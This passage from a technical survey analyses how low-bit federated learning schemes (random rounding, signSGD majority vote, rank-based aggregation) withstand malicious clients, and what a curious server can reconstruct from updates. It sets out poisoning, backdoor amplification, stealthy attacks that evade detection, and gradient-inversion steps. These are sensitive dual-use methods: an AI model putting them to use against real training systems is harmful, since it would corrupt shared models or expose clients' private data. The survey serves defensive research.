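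(90 × 0.001 − 10 × 0.01)/100 = −0.0001,

instead of +0.001. With nine attackers, it is still just positive, at 0.00001.

If a fraction α of the clients is malicious, the expected average in the direction of x is (1 − α)|x| − αB. This reaches zero when α = r/(1 + r), where r = |x|/B.

| Honest value as a share of the range (r) | Malicious clients needed to cancel it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
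| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.10% |

In the example, r is 0.1 and the threshold is 9.1%. If the clients are ten hospitals, a single malicious one is 10% of the clients, which exceeds the threshold. Honest updates usually shrink as training converges, so with a fixed B the threshold falls over time. A smaller B would raise the threshold but also clip more honest values.

Heterogeneous data also lower the threshold, because the threshold depends on the average of the honest values. If half the honest clients hold +0.005 and half hold −0.003, their average is 0.001 and the threshold is again 9.1%, although a typical honest value is about four times as large in magnitude as before.

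The attack is hard to detect in any one round, since the average is negative about half the time with ten attackers and 13% of the time when everyone is honest. But the effect accumulates over many rounds. If the honest value stayed at 0.001 for 1,000 rounds, the averages would add up to about −0.1 instead of +1, and rounding noise would change that total by only about 0.03 either way.

In practice, honest clients' updates usually counter the attack more strongly as the model gets worse. The weight settles where the average honest update x cancels the attackers' push, at |x| = αB/(1 − α). With 10% attackers and B = 0.01, this is about 0.0011. If each honest client's update corrects a tenth of the weight's distance from its best value, the weight ends up about 0.011 from that value. The attackers cannot drive it arbitrarily far, but they can hold it there for as long as they take part, and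 do the same to every other weight at once. A weight that hardly affects the honest clients' loss can drift much further, because their updates do little to correct it.

Making clients prove that they rounded at random would not fully solve the problem. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, point out that even when cryptographic proofs enforce honest computation, a client can see its random output and drop out if it dislikes the result. They study the collection of private statistics, but a client could do the same with rounding. In the example above, a client that reports only when it draws −0.01 would report in 45% of rounds and always send the value it wants. This works for only a few coordinates at a time, because the client must send or discard its whole update. The chance that ten chosen coordinates all come out as −0.01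 is about one in 3,000.

### Limiting each coordinate or the whole update

Norm clipping is a common alternative. The server chooses a limit T and scales down any update whose Euclidean norm exceeds T so that its norm equals T. The update keeps its direction and full precision.

Suppose the model has a million coordinates and the honest value is 0.001 on each. An honest update then has norm 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, so the server can set T = 1. After two-value rounding with B = 0.01, every coordinate is −0.01 or +0.01, so every update has norm 10, whether the client is honest or malicious. Rounding therefore allows an attacker ten times the norm that T = 1 would, but prevents it from concentrating that norm in a few coordinates.

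The table shows the expected average on a coordinate under attack, with 100 clients in total. Without an attack it would be +0.001.

| Attack | Norm clipping (T = 1) | Two-value rounding (B = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten attackers oppose every coordinate | +0.0008 | −0.0001 |
| One attacker opposes a single coordinate | −0.0090 | +0.00089 |
| Ten attackers oppose a single coordinate | −0.099 | −0.0001 |

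Norm clipping protects better than rounding against an attack spread over all coordinates. Each attacker can send a value no lower than −0.001 in each coordinate, which cancels only one honest client, so attackers must make up half the clients to bring the average to zero. Rounding is better against an attack on a single coordinate, because norm clipping lets the attacker send −1 there.

An attacker that spreads a norm of 1 evenly over k coordinates can send 1/√k on each. When k is 10,000, which is 1% of the model, this equals 0.01. Rounding sets the tighter limit for attacks on fewer coordinates than that, and norm clipping does for attacks on more. In general, the two limits are equal at (T/B)² coordinates.

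A server that receives full-precision updates can clip each coordinate to ±0.01 and also clip the norm to 1. If clients send two-value messages, the server cannot usefully limit the norm, because every valid message has the same norm. It could ask clients to clip before rounding, but a malicious client would ignore the request.

Allowing a third value, zero, partly restores the norm limit. An honest client with 0.001 at every coordinate would send +0.01 a tenth of the time and zero otherwise, so its message would have about 100,000 non-zero coordinates. The server can reject messages with many more than that. An attacker could then oppose the honest clients on only a tenth of the coordinates in each round, though it could still choose which ones. Its message would average −0.001 per coordinate, the same as under norm clipping.

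### Rounding the weights themselves

Some schemes round a client's trained weights instead of its update. FedDiscrete, for example, rounds each weight randomly and without bias to one of two values. In FedVote (Yue, Wong and colleagues, 2021), clients train with weights confined to a fixed range, then send each weight as one of two or three values, which the server combines by voting.

If the server averages weights that clients have rounded to −W or +W, the same bound applies, with W in place of B and the weight in place of x. A malicious client therefore can't scale its contribution without limit, but it can still shift the average by a large amount compared with honest training, because weights are usually much larger than their changes in one round. Suppose W = 0.1 and honest training would change a weight by 0.001 in one round. One malicious client among 100 can shift the average by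 up to 0.002, twice the honest change. If clients instead round their updates with B = 0.01, the attacker can shift it by only 0.00011.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Method Against Poisoning Attacks in Cloud-edge Federated Learning Systems*, describe a different method, also called FedDiscrete, in which each client ranks a network's connections by their scores. The method measures how much each client contributes and uses this to penalise suspected attackers when the server sends out the updated ranking. They report strong resistance to poisoning whether the clients' data is similar or heterogeneous.

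### Replacing updates with rankings

In *FRL*, Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) designed federated rank learning, the basic ranking method, to shrink the set of messages an attacker can choose from. The network's random initial weights never change, and training only decides which connections, or edges, to keep. In each layer, every client ranks the edges by how useful they are on its own data, giving 0 to the least useful. The server adds up each edge's ranks and keeps the half with the highest totals.

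A client must use each rank exactly once, so it cannot give every edge an extreme value. Honest clients also use the full range of ranks, whereas under two-value rounding an honest client's expected contribution is often a small fraction of B. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the counterpart of the influence bound, showing that *m* malicious clients can change an edge's total by at most *m*(N − 1) in a layer with N edges.

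Mozaffari and colleagues divided image datasets unevenly among 1,000 or more clients, of which 25 took part in each round. They tested each method in the table against an attack designed for it. The numbers are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Method | No attackers | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 85.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 84.9 | 56.3 | 20.5 |
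| Multi-Krum (drops outlying updates) | 84.7 | 58.8 | 25.6 |
| Signs with majority vote | 79.1 | 39.7 | 10.0 |
| Full rankings | 85.3 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| Top half of each ranking | 77.6 | 41.7 | 39.7 |

Full rankings were the most robust by a wide margin. Upload size doesn't explain this, since a full ranking took 13.1 MB, compared with 0.63 MB for signs and 20.1 MB for a full-precision update. Sending only the top half of each ranking saved bandwidth but lost most of the robustness.

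They also bound the probability that attackers remove a useful edge, using a simpler rule. Each client reports only whether the edge belongs in the top half, and the server keeps it if more than half of the clients say yes. If an honest client says yes with probability *p*, and a fraction α of the n clients is malicious, the probability of losing the edge is at most

½ · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/n) / (*p* + α(1 − 2*p*) − ½).

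With 25 clients and *p* = 0.8, the formula gives 13% without attackers and 22% when 20% of the clients are attackers. It assumes that each attacker reverses the answer it gets from its own data, so an attacker sometimes votes for the edge by mistake and does less damage than a better-informed one would.

Mozaffari and colleagues argue that the bound also covers the real method, because ranks carry more detail than yes-or-no answers. But that detail can help an attacker. Suppose five clients rank 100 edges from 0 to 99, the server keeps the 50 edges with the highest totals, and the four honest clients send identical rankings. Under the yes-or-no rule, the fifth client can't change the result. When the server adds up ranks, the fifth client can give its lowest ranks to the 12 edges just above the cutoff and its highest ranks to the 12 just below. An edge that the honest clients rank 61 can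 then total 4 × 61 + 0 = 244, while one they rank 38 totals 4 × 38 + 99 = 251. One client in five can thus replace 12 of the 50 edges.

### Attacks on rankings

Gong and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. Reversing the whole ranking, which Mozaffari and colleagues had treated as the worst case, wastes most of the attacker's influence on edges far from the cut. The newer attack estimates the honest totals from the malicious clients' own clean data or from the previous round's ranking. It then finds the edges close enough to the cut to move across it, and searches for the ranks that shift these edges most.

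With one malicious client among 25, about a tenth of the edges were close enough to the cut to be vulnerable, rising to all of them with 40% malicious clients. Gong and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets, mostly with 20% malicious clients, and added existing robust aggregation rules to the ranking method. Overall, the models lost 53% of their accuracy to the attack, 3.7 times as much as to earlier attacks. A loss of that size would take a model from 85% accuracy to about 40%.

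An attacker may prefer a smaller, controlled loss of accuracy. In *Beyond Denial-of-Service*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) consider a company that wants a competitor's model to be slightly worse than its own without anyone noticing. Their attackers save the global ranking from the round in which the model first reaches the accuracy they want. In later rounds, they find the edges that honest training would add or remove relative to that ranking and push them back toward their saved positions.

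To hold the model at the target accuracy, the attackers also widen the gap in total rank between the edges the server keeps and those it rejects. Among the kept edges, they give the highest ranks to those nearest the cutoff, and among the rejected edges, the lowest ranks to those nearest it. Honest clients then have to change an edge's total by much more to move it across the cutoff. With 20% malicious clients, the final accuracy differed from the target by 0.224% on average across seven datasets and nine aggregation rules. The attackers did not need to see any honest client's ranking.

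Restricting the format therefore stopped attacks that depend on sending huge or finely tuned numbers, but other attacks replaced them. Each edge is either kept or dropped, so an attacker can concentrate on the edges near the cutoff.

### Backdoors

The ranking results are for overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes, so they do not show how well a restricted format stops backdoors.

A fixed range rules out the one-round attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which relied on scaling up the update, but a client could still plant a backdoor gradually by training on poisoned data and then following the protocol. Random rounding is unbiased for that client's update, as it is for any other, so it adds noise to the average but does not weaken the backdoor.

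A client that also controls its messages can strengthen the backdoor while sending only values the protocol allows. It sends +B wherever its poisoned update is positive and −B wherever it is negative, instead of rounding at random. If a typical coordinate of the update is 0.001 and B is 0.01, this amplifies the update tenfold. Clipping updates to the norm of an honest update would prevent this amplification, provided the poisoned update is already as large as an honest one.

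Honest clients also tend to oppose a backdoor less than an attack on accuracy. For example, if a text model's inputs are word counts and no honest client uses the trigger word, the honest gradient for that word's weight is zero, so honest clients don't counteract the attacker there. With 100 clients and B = 0.01, one attacker contributes 0.0001 to the average per round. The other 99 clients round zero to ±0.01 at random, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.001. The attacker's total push and the accumulated noise are both about 0.01 after 100 rounds, but after 10,000 rounds the push is 1 and the noise is about 0.1.

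Rounding noise thus delays such a backdoor but does not prevent it. If 100 organisations all take part in every round, one malicious member is enough to plant it. If the server samples 100 phones per round from a large population, the attacker needs to control about 1% of the phones to have one present in a typical round.

### Attacks that stay within honest limits

Under two-value rounding, a server can't identify an attacker from any single value, because honest clients also send −B and +B. If the server can see individual messages, it may still catch the attacker by comparing whole updates. In the example with a million coordinates at 0.001, two honest clients send the same value on an average of 50.5% of coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. An attacker that always sends −0.01 matches an honest client on only about 45%, far below the normal range for honest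 clients.

If the attacker opposes the honest clients on 1,000 coordinates and rounds the rest honestly, its expected match falls by 0.0055 percentage points, about a tenth of the standard deviation. A comparison in a single round would not reveal this. To detect the attack, the server would have to track the same client over many rounds or know which coordinates to check.

Attackers use similar restraint against defences for full-precision updates. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues design malicious updates that stay inside the region a defence accepts. The attackers use the server's last combined update to estimate the centre of that region. They keep their own updates close enough to that estimate in direction to be accepted, and choose deviations that move the model further off course over many rounds.

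An attack's effect also depends on whether it is consistent across rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) observed in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that earlier attacks coordinated malicious clients only within each round, so their effects partly cancelled from one round to the next. Two-value rounding does not prevent a consistent attack, because malicious clients can agree once on a sign for each target coordinate and send it whenever the server selects them.

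## How many malicious clients can a majority vote over signs withstand?

When a server averages rounded updates, a malicious client can always send the full ±B, while honest values are usually much smaller. A majority vote over signs gives every client equal weight. Each client sends +1 or −1 for each coordinate, whatever the size of its gradient, and the server adopts the more common sign. If all honest clients send the same sign, attackers need at least half the votes to block it. But honest clients often disagree because they train on random batches or hold different data, and each honest vote for the wrong sign reduces the number of attackers needed.

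### signSGD with majority vote

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) designed the method in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* for machines in a data centre, which can all draw on the same data. In each round, every machine computes a gradient on a random batch of examples and sends its signs to the server. The server adds up the signs for each coordinate and returns the sign of the total. Each machine then moves each weight by a fixed step in the direction opposite to the returned sign, since the gradient points towards higher error. Messages to and from the server use one bit per coordinate.

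Suppose 100 clients vote on a coordinate where every honest gradient is positive. If 49 of them are malicious and vote −1, the positive sign still wins by 51 votes to 49. Each vote moves the weight by a fixed step, which limits the harm when attackers win. With a step of 0.0001, attackers who win every vote need 10,000 rounds to move a weight by 1.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that training converges when fewer than half of the clients are attackers, but their proof covers only "blind" attackers. A blind attacker multiplies its own gradient estimate by numbers chosen before seeing it. It can invert, randomise or rescale its gradient, but it has no access to the true gradient.

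This restriction matters because a blind attacker sometimes votes correctly by accident. Suppose an honest machine gets the sign right with probability *p*. An attacker that inverts its own estimate is then right with probability 1 − *p*. If a share α of the machines attack in this way, the expected share of correct votes is

(1 − α)*p* + α(1 − *p*),

which is more than one half whenever α is below one half and *p* is above it.

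The proof assumes that the noise in each gradient is symmetric with a single peak, which ensures that *p* is above one half. The noise that Bernstein and colleagues measured while training an image classifier roughly fit this assumption. Without symmetry, rare large values can make the sign wrong most of the time, as in the earlier example of an estimate that is +4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise.

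The theorem's bound on the average gradient contains a noise term proportional to 1/(1 − 2α), where α is the fraction of machines that are malicious. With 40% attackers, this term is five times as large as with none, and with 49% it is 50 times as large. The term shrinks with the square root of the number of machines, so offsetting 40% attackers takes 25 times as many machines. The theorem also sets the batch size equal to the number of rounds. Training for 10,000 rounds would therefore require each machine to process 10,000 examples per round, which is more than many phones hold.

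Even then, the theorem guarantees only that training approaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero. That point could be a poor local minimum, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that powerful attackers may steer training to one. They present the vote mainly as protection against lesser faults such as network errors.

In one experiment, seven machines trained an image classifier on the ImageNet photo collection while up to three of them inverted their signs. The model still learned with three attackers (43% of the machines), although training was slightly unstable until the step size was reduced. In a smaller test, also with seven machines, Multi-Krum could be set to handle at most two attackers and collapsed when there were more. The majority vote lost accuracy more gradually.

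### Attackers that know the true gradient

Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, removed the blindness assumption. Their attackers know the true gradient, see what the honest clients send and coordinate with one another. Since a client can send only a sign, the most these attackers can do to a single vote is all to send the wrong one. The expected share of correct votes then falls to (1 − α)*p*, which exceeds one half only if

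α < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

| Chance that an honest vote is right (*p*) | Share of attackers must stay below |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.55 | 9.1% |
| 0.51 | 2.0% |

A majority vote can therefore withstand nearly half of the clients being malicious only if honest clients almost always send the correct sign. Training also slows down well before the share of attackers reaches the limit. With *p* = 0.75, the noise term in the convergence bound is 2.2 times as large with 20% attackers as with none, and 8.4 times as large with 30%.

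In practice, *p* falls during training. If the gradient is as large as the standard deviation of its noise, the analysis guarantees that *p* is at least 0.72, so the vote tolerates up to 31% attackers. Once the gradient shrinks to a tenth of that standard deviation, the guaranteed minimum is 0.525 and the vote tolerates up to 4.8%. Restoring the original ratio requires batches 100 times as large. Mengoli and colleagues keep the 2018 theorem's requirement that the batch size equal the number of rounds.

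One experiment tested the effect of batch size with 27 clients training a digit recogniser. The attackers voted among themselves to estimate the signs of the true gradient, then all sent the opposite signs.

| Examples per batch | Rounds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 500 | failed with more than 33% attackers |
| 256 | 200 | failed with 48% attackers |
| 512 | 200 | still learned with 48% attackers |

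They ran each setting only once, but the pattern fits the theory.

The 2025 guarantee still does not cover which critical point training reaches. Opposing the honest clients on every coordinate does the most damage to the vote in a single round, but an attacker with another goal, such as a backdoor, may prefer to oppose them on only a few. Mengoli and colleagues also do not analyze heterogeneous data or very large models.

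### When honest clients disagree

Suppose three honest clients have gradients of 1, 1 and −4 for the same weight. The mean is −0.67, so the weight should increase. But two of the three signs are positive, so the vote is positive and the server decreases the weight. If the gradients stay like this, the vote is wrong in every round, even without an attacker.

*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that with an odd number of clients, the vote gives the sign of the median gradient. This does little harm when the clients' data are similar, because the median is then close to the mean, but when the data differ, training can stop at the wrong place. In one example, the best values of a weight for three clients are 1, 2 and 10, and each client's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. The mean, 4.33, minimises the average loss, but the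 vote settles at about 2. Voting on plain signs also gave very poor accuracy when ten machines trained a digit recogniser and each held only one or two of the ten digits.

Disagreement among honest clients also helps attackers. If 60 of 100 honest clients vote for the correct sign and 40 vote against it, 20 attackers are enough to tie the vote, and they make up only 17% of all clients. The server also can't just give the outlier more influence, because the client with the gradient of −4 may be malicious, in which case the vote for + was right. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes the general difficulty that a server can mistake a malicious gradient for one from an honest client with unusual data. Xiang and Su add that with heterogeneous data, no system can tolerate every share of attackers up to one half, even if all gradients are bounded.

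### Random rounding before the vote

Two-value rounding can correct the bias towards the median. With B = 4, each of the two clients with a gradient of 1 sends + with probability 5/8, and the client with −4 always sends −. If + counts as 1 and − as −1, the expected total is 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, which has the correct sign.

The actual vote is less reliable than its expected value. It is wrongly positive whenever both clients with a gradient of 1 send +, which has probability (5/8)² = 0.39. The three voters therefore get the sign right only 61% of the time. In the same proportions, 33 clients get it right 89% of the time, and 99 clients 98% of the time.

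With few clients, random rounding can make the vote wrong more often than right. If the gradients are 1.9, 1.9 and −4, their mean is slightly negative, but with B = 4 the vote is positive 54% of the time. Raising B to 40 lowers this only to just below 50%.

Jin, Huang and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. Each client applies two-value rounding and sends the resulting sign, and the server takes a majority vote. They prove that with M honest clients the vote is wrong with probability at most

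(1 − *x*²)^(M/2),

where *x* is the size of the mean gradient divided by B. The number of clients needed therefore grows roughly as 1/*x*². In the example with gradients of 1, 1 and −4, *x* is one sixth, and the formula guarantees an error rate of 5% or less with 213 clients. If *x* is 0.1, it takes about 600 clients, and if *x* is 0.01, about 60,000. These are worst-case figures, since 99 clients already achieve an error rate of about 2% in the example. But gradients shrink as training proceeds, so a fixed range needs ever more clients to keep the vote reliable.

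The convergence theorem reflects this. It assumes that each client computes its gradient on all its data and that B is at least as large as every gradient. Training then approaches a neighbourhood of a critical point, and the neighbourhood shrinks as the number of clients grows. Jin and colleagues can remove the remaining gap by letting B grow with the fourth root of the number of rounds, but this slows convergence.

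Two-value rounding is equivalent to adding a random number drawn uniformly from −B to +B and then taking the sign. Chen and colleagues earlier proposed adding noise before taking the sign to bring the expected median closer to the mean. They warned that more noise might also make the vote easier to attack, because spreading out the honest values lets attackers shift the median further.

Xiang and Su object that the Stochastic-Sign SGD analysis "contains major flaws" with no easy fix. Their example, Theorem 6, concerns a differentially private variant of the method, and their point-by-point comparison also places the flawed arguments in the analysis of that variant. The error formula above for plain two-value rounding does not depend on Theorem 6. Xiang and Su also criticise the original for requiring bounded gradients and for giving no explicit convergence rate, which their own version, β-StoSign,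 does provide.

### How random votes help attackers

Unbiased rounding often makes honest clients vote against the sign of their own gradients. In the earlier example, with B = 0.01 and honest values of 0.001, about 45% of honest votes have the wrong sign. The r/(1 + r) threshold of 9.1% applies to the expected vote as it does to the average. With plain signs, the honest clients would all vote the same way, and attackers would have to make up 50% of the clients to tie the vote.

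Plain signs do better only when honest clients mostly agree. The next table shows the share of attackers at which the expected vote ties when B = 4.

| Honest gradients | Mean | Plain signs | Random rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All +1 | +1 | 50% | 20% |
| Three quarters +1, one quarter −1 | +0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| Two thirds +1, one third −4 | −0.67 | wrong without attackers | 14% |

Rounding reduces the vote's tolerance for malicious clients by more than half in the first two rows, but it makes the expected vote correct in the last row. A smaller range would reduce the loss of tolerance, but a range below 4 would clip the large gradient in the last row.

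Jin and colleagues derive a corresponding limit. On each coordinate, the number of attackers can be no larger than the absolute value of the sum of the honest gradients, divided by B. If M honest clients all have the same gradient and B equals its size, the vote can tolerate M − 1 attackers, or just under half of all clients. For gradients of 1, 1 and −4 with B = 4, the limit is 0.5, so the guarantee does not cover even one attacker. They define the overall guarantee by the weakest coordinate, so it covers no attackers whenever the honest gradients nearly cancel on any one coordinate. This is stricter than necessary, because a wrong vote does little harm where the mean gradient is close to zero.

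In the digit recognition experiments, each of the 31 honest clients held only some of the ten digits, and the attackers always sent the opposite of the true gradient's signs. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Attackers | Plain signs, 2 digits per client | Random rounding, 2 digits per client | Plain signs, 4 digits per client | Random rounding, 4 digits per client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
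| 0 | 70.0 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 92.3 |

Random rounding did better throughout, as expected with such heterogeneous data. Four attackers are only 11% of the clients, so these results do not show that random rounding can withstand close to half of the clients being malicious. The rounding columns also use the best possible range, the largest honest gradient on each coordinate, which a real server would not know. With fixed ranges, accuracy fell faster under attack when B was larger.

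Error feedback can reduce accuracy under attack. Jin and colleagues also tried error feedback on the server, which stores the difference between the average vote and its sign and carries it into the next round. Without attackers, this lets training approach the critical point itself. With three attackers in a photo-classification test, accuracy was lower than without error feedback, probably because the server carried the effects of lost votes forward.

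### Weighting votes by past agreement

A server can try to withstand more malicious clients by giving less weight to those that often disagree with the result of the vote. In the credit scheme of Jin and colleagues, every client starts with a credit of 1. After each round, the server adds the share of coordinates on which the client agreed with the vote and subtracts the share on which it disagreed. The server weights the client's next vote by this credit and ignores clients whose credit is negative. The scheme relies on the early rounds, when gradients are large and the vote is usually right.

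In the photo-classification test, training with ordinary votes failed when there were five attackers and 31 honest clients. With weighted votes, five attackers had almost no effect, and accuracy with ten attackers (24% of the clients) was higher than with ordinary votes and one attacker.

*Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method, FedVote, in which clients randomly round their trained weights, rather than their updates, to −1 or +1. The server calculates the share of clients that sent +1 for each weight, and the clients start the next round from these shares.

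In expectation, this gives the same result as averaging the clients' unrounded weights, so plain FedVote is vulnerable in the same way as an average. If every honest client has a weight of 0.2 before rounding, attackers can reverse the weight's expected sign by making up 17% of clients. If the honest weight is 0.9, they need to make up 47%. A training function that pushes weights closer to −1 or +1 would make the vote harder to reverse, but a very steep one slows learning. On a set of clothing images, the steepest function tested gave 88.2% accuracy after 20 rounds, compared with 90.4% for a gentler one.

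Yue and colleagues found that the accuracy of plain FedVote dropped rapidly as they added attackers. Their protected version weights each client by how often it has agreed with the majority, with recent rounds counting most. In tests on heterogeneous photo data with 16 honest clients and up to 15 attackers (48% of the total), its accuracy fell by less than 7% whether the attackers inverted their votes, trained on false labels or voted at random. This is the highest share of attackers in any of these tests on heterogeneous data, but no proof covers it, because the convergence theorem applies only to clients with similar data and no attackers. Without attackers, a variant with weights of −1, 0 or +1 raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.6% on heterogeneous data from the same photo collection.

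Both schemes treat the result of the vote as correct. If attackers win most of the early votes, they gain credit and the honest clients lose it. An honest client with rare data can also lose influence because it often disagrees with the majority. An attacker that opposes the others on only 1% of coordinates keeps nearly all its credit, so weighting offers little protection against a backdoor that needs few changes. The server must also recognise each client from round to round, which is practical for ten hospitals but not for phones that take part once.

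### Repeating the computation before voting

Another approach, *election coding*, makes each honest vote more reliable. *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the server divide the data into parts and give each part to several machines. Each machine computes the sign of the gradient on each of its parts and sends only the majority sign. The server then takes a majority vote over the machines.

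Suppose the sign from one part of the data is right 60% of the time. If each machine takes the majority over three independent parts, its vote is right 65% of the time, and the share of attackers that the final vote can tolerate rises from 17% to 23%. Honest machines also agree more often when they share more of the data. If every machine processes all the data, the honest machines all send the same sign, and attackers must make up at least half of all machines to stop that sign from winning.

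Sohn and colleagues developed two ways of assigning parts of the data to machines. The first follows a fixed pattern and guarantees the same result as an honest vote over all the parts, as long as fewer than half the machines are attackers. But it requires a lot of extra computation. With five machines and one attacker, each machine processes an average of 3.8 of the five parts, and with nine machines and three attackers, 7.9 of the nine. The second assigns parts at random. In theory, its error rate is below 1% with 40 machines, 20% of them attackers, and a gradient as large as its noise, but each machine has to process about 24 parts.

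Much less repetition was enough in their experiments. They trained an image classifier on 5, 9 or 15 machines, of which 20% to 47% were malicious. Randomly assigning two or three parts per machine raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points when about a fifth of the machines were malicious, and by 15 to 30 points when the share was larger. With three attackers among nine machines, election coding with two parts per machine reached 88% accuracy in 609 minutes, while the ordinary vote never reached it.

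This method suits a data centre, where any machine may process any part of the data. In federated learning, clients would have to share their data with one another, which the approach is designed to avoid. Sohn and colleagues also assume that the machines themselves are trustworthy and that attackers alter only the messages they send. A malicious client could send the same false votes, and it would also receive other clients' private data.

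## What can a curious server reconstruct from a low-bit update?

The server normally receives each client's message separately so that it can average the updates or count the votes. A curious server can keep these messages and search for the data that produced them. Early tests suggested that rounding updates to eight bits could prevent this, but later attacks recovered recognisable images from updates with only one bit per coordinate.

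### How much fits in the message

Even an update with one bit per coordinate can hold many images, as the digit recogniser showed. With a million coordinates, it takes up 125,000 bytes, enough for about 40 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 bytes each.

Capacity is an upper bound on what the server could learn, and the leakage may be far smaller. If a client flipped a fair coin for every coordinate, its message would still be 125,000 bytes long but would reveal nothing about its data.

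Two-value rounding is close to flipping a fair coin when the honest values are small compared with the range B. If no value exceeds rB in absolute value, each message bit carries at most 1 − H bits of information about the update, where H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) and *p* = (1 + r)/2. The client rounds each coordinate independently, so the limit for the whole message is the sum of the limits for its coordinates.

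| Largest honest value as a share of the range (r) | Information per coordinate, at most | Total for a million coordinates, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 bit | 125,000 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.19 bits | 24,000 bytes |
| 0.1 | 0.0072 bits | 900 bytes |
| 0.01 | 0.000072 bits | 9 bytes |

Nine bytes are too few to store a photograph but enough to identify one from a known set, since picking one picture out of a million takes only 20 bits. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2025) describes a server that suspects a client's example comes from a dataset it already has. The server computes the update that each candidate would produce and looks for a match. If every coordinate is 1% of the range, the rounded message agrees in sign with the right candidate on about 50.5% of a million coordinates. It agrees with an unrelated candidate on about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points,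 so the right candidate stands out by ten standard deviations.

Plain signs and QSGD don't have the protection shown in the lower rows of the table, because signs involve no randomness and QSGD's noise shrinks with the update.

### How gradient inversion works

A server can recover the input to some layers of a network by dividing one gradient by another. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for a weight is the input to that weight multiplied by an error term, and the gradient for the neuron's bias (a constant it adds) is the error term itself. Suppose a client trains on one example with inputs 0.2 and 0.8, and the error term is −0.3. The gradients are −0.06 and −0.24 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. The server can divide each weight gradient by the bias gradient to get 0.2 and 0.8. If the client sends only signs, the server receives three minus signs and can't recover the inputs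 by division.

Gradient inversion is a more general method, which Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. It works as follows:

1. The server makes up an image of random noise and a label.
2. It runs them through the model it sent to the client and computes the update they would have produced.
3. It adds up the squared differences between this update and the client's.
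4. It changes the image and label slightly to reduce that total, then goes back to step 2.

As the two updates become more alike, the made-up image usually comes to resemble the client's. Zhu and colleagues recovered photographs almost pixel for pixel in up to 1,200 iterations. For text, they searched over the vectors that represent words, then chose the real word nearest to each vector. Within 30 iterations, random words turned into nearly exact copies of sentences from a conference website.

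The label is often easier to recover than the image. If a client trains an image classifier on one example, the last layer's gradients are typically negative for the true class and positive for every other class. Zhang and colleagues explain that attackers read the label from this difference in sign, which remains when a client sends only signs.

Two-value rounding makes the label harder to infer but may not hide it. Suppose the last layer has 512 weights for each of ten classes, and an untrained model assigns equal probability to every class. If the gradients are −0.1B for the true class, they are about +0.011B for the others. A server that picks the class with the most minus signs is right about 81% of the time.

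Signs can reveal an image in a similar way, because each sign narrows the range of possible images. Suppose a pixel has an unknown brightness x between 0 and 1, and ten coordinates of the update are proportional to x − 0.05, x − 0.15, and so on up to x − 0.95. If the first six are positive and the last four negative, x must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. A real update depends on all pixels at once, so the server has to search for an image that fits all the signs, but it has thousands or millions of signs to narrow the search.

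### The early case for rounding as a defence

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether less precise updates would stop their attack. The table shows the accuracy of an image classifier trained with each kind of update on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes.

| What the client sends | Model accuracy | Attack recovers images? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-precision gradient | 76.3% | yes |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | yes |
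| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | no |
| Gradient plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.001 | 73.3% | yes |
| Gradient plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 | 45.3% | no |

Rounding updates to eight-bit integers stopped the attack but reduced the model's accuracy by more than 22 percentage points. Alistarh and colleagues lost only about a third of a percentage point with eight-bit QSGD on ImageNet. The integer rounding in this test was therefore probably much cruder than eight bits require, and a more accurate eight-bit scheme might also have left the attacker more information.

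Ovi, Dey and colleagues reported protection without such a large loss in *Mixed Quantization Enabled Federated Learning to Tackle Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Their clients round some layers of a small network to 8 bits and others to 16. Two search attacks recovered a training image within 40 iterations without rounding, but neither had recovered anything after 450 iterations with it. Four other attacks also failed. Accuracy was on average 15% higher than with the competing defences, which added noise or deleted small gradients.

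This defence relies on secrecy as well as rounding. The clients do not tell the server the range of values in each layer or how they rounded them, and the server averages the integers without decoding them. But hiding the range adds only two unknowns per layer, the minimum and maximum, and an attacker could search for these along with the image. Ovi and colleagues tested only existing attacks, so they do not show what an attack designed for this defence could do.

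Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks of that period relied on strong assumptions about the set-up and became much weaker without them. They concluded that clients could defend against the best attacks of the time with little loss of accuracy.

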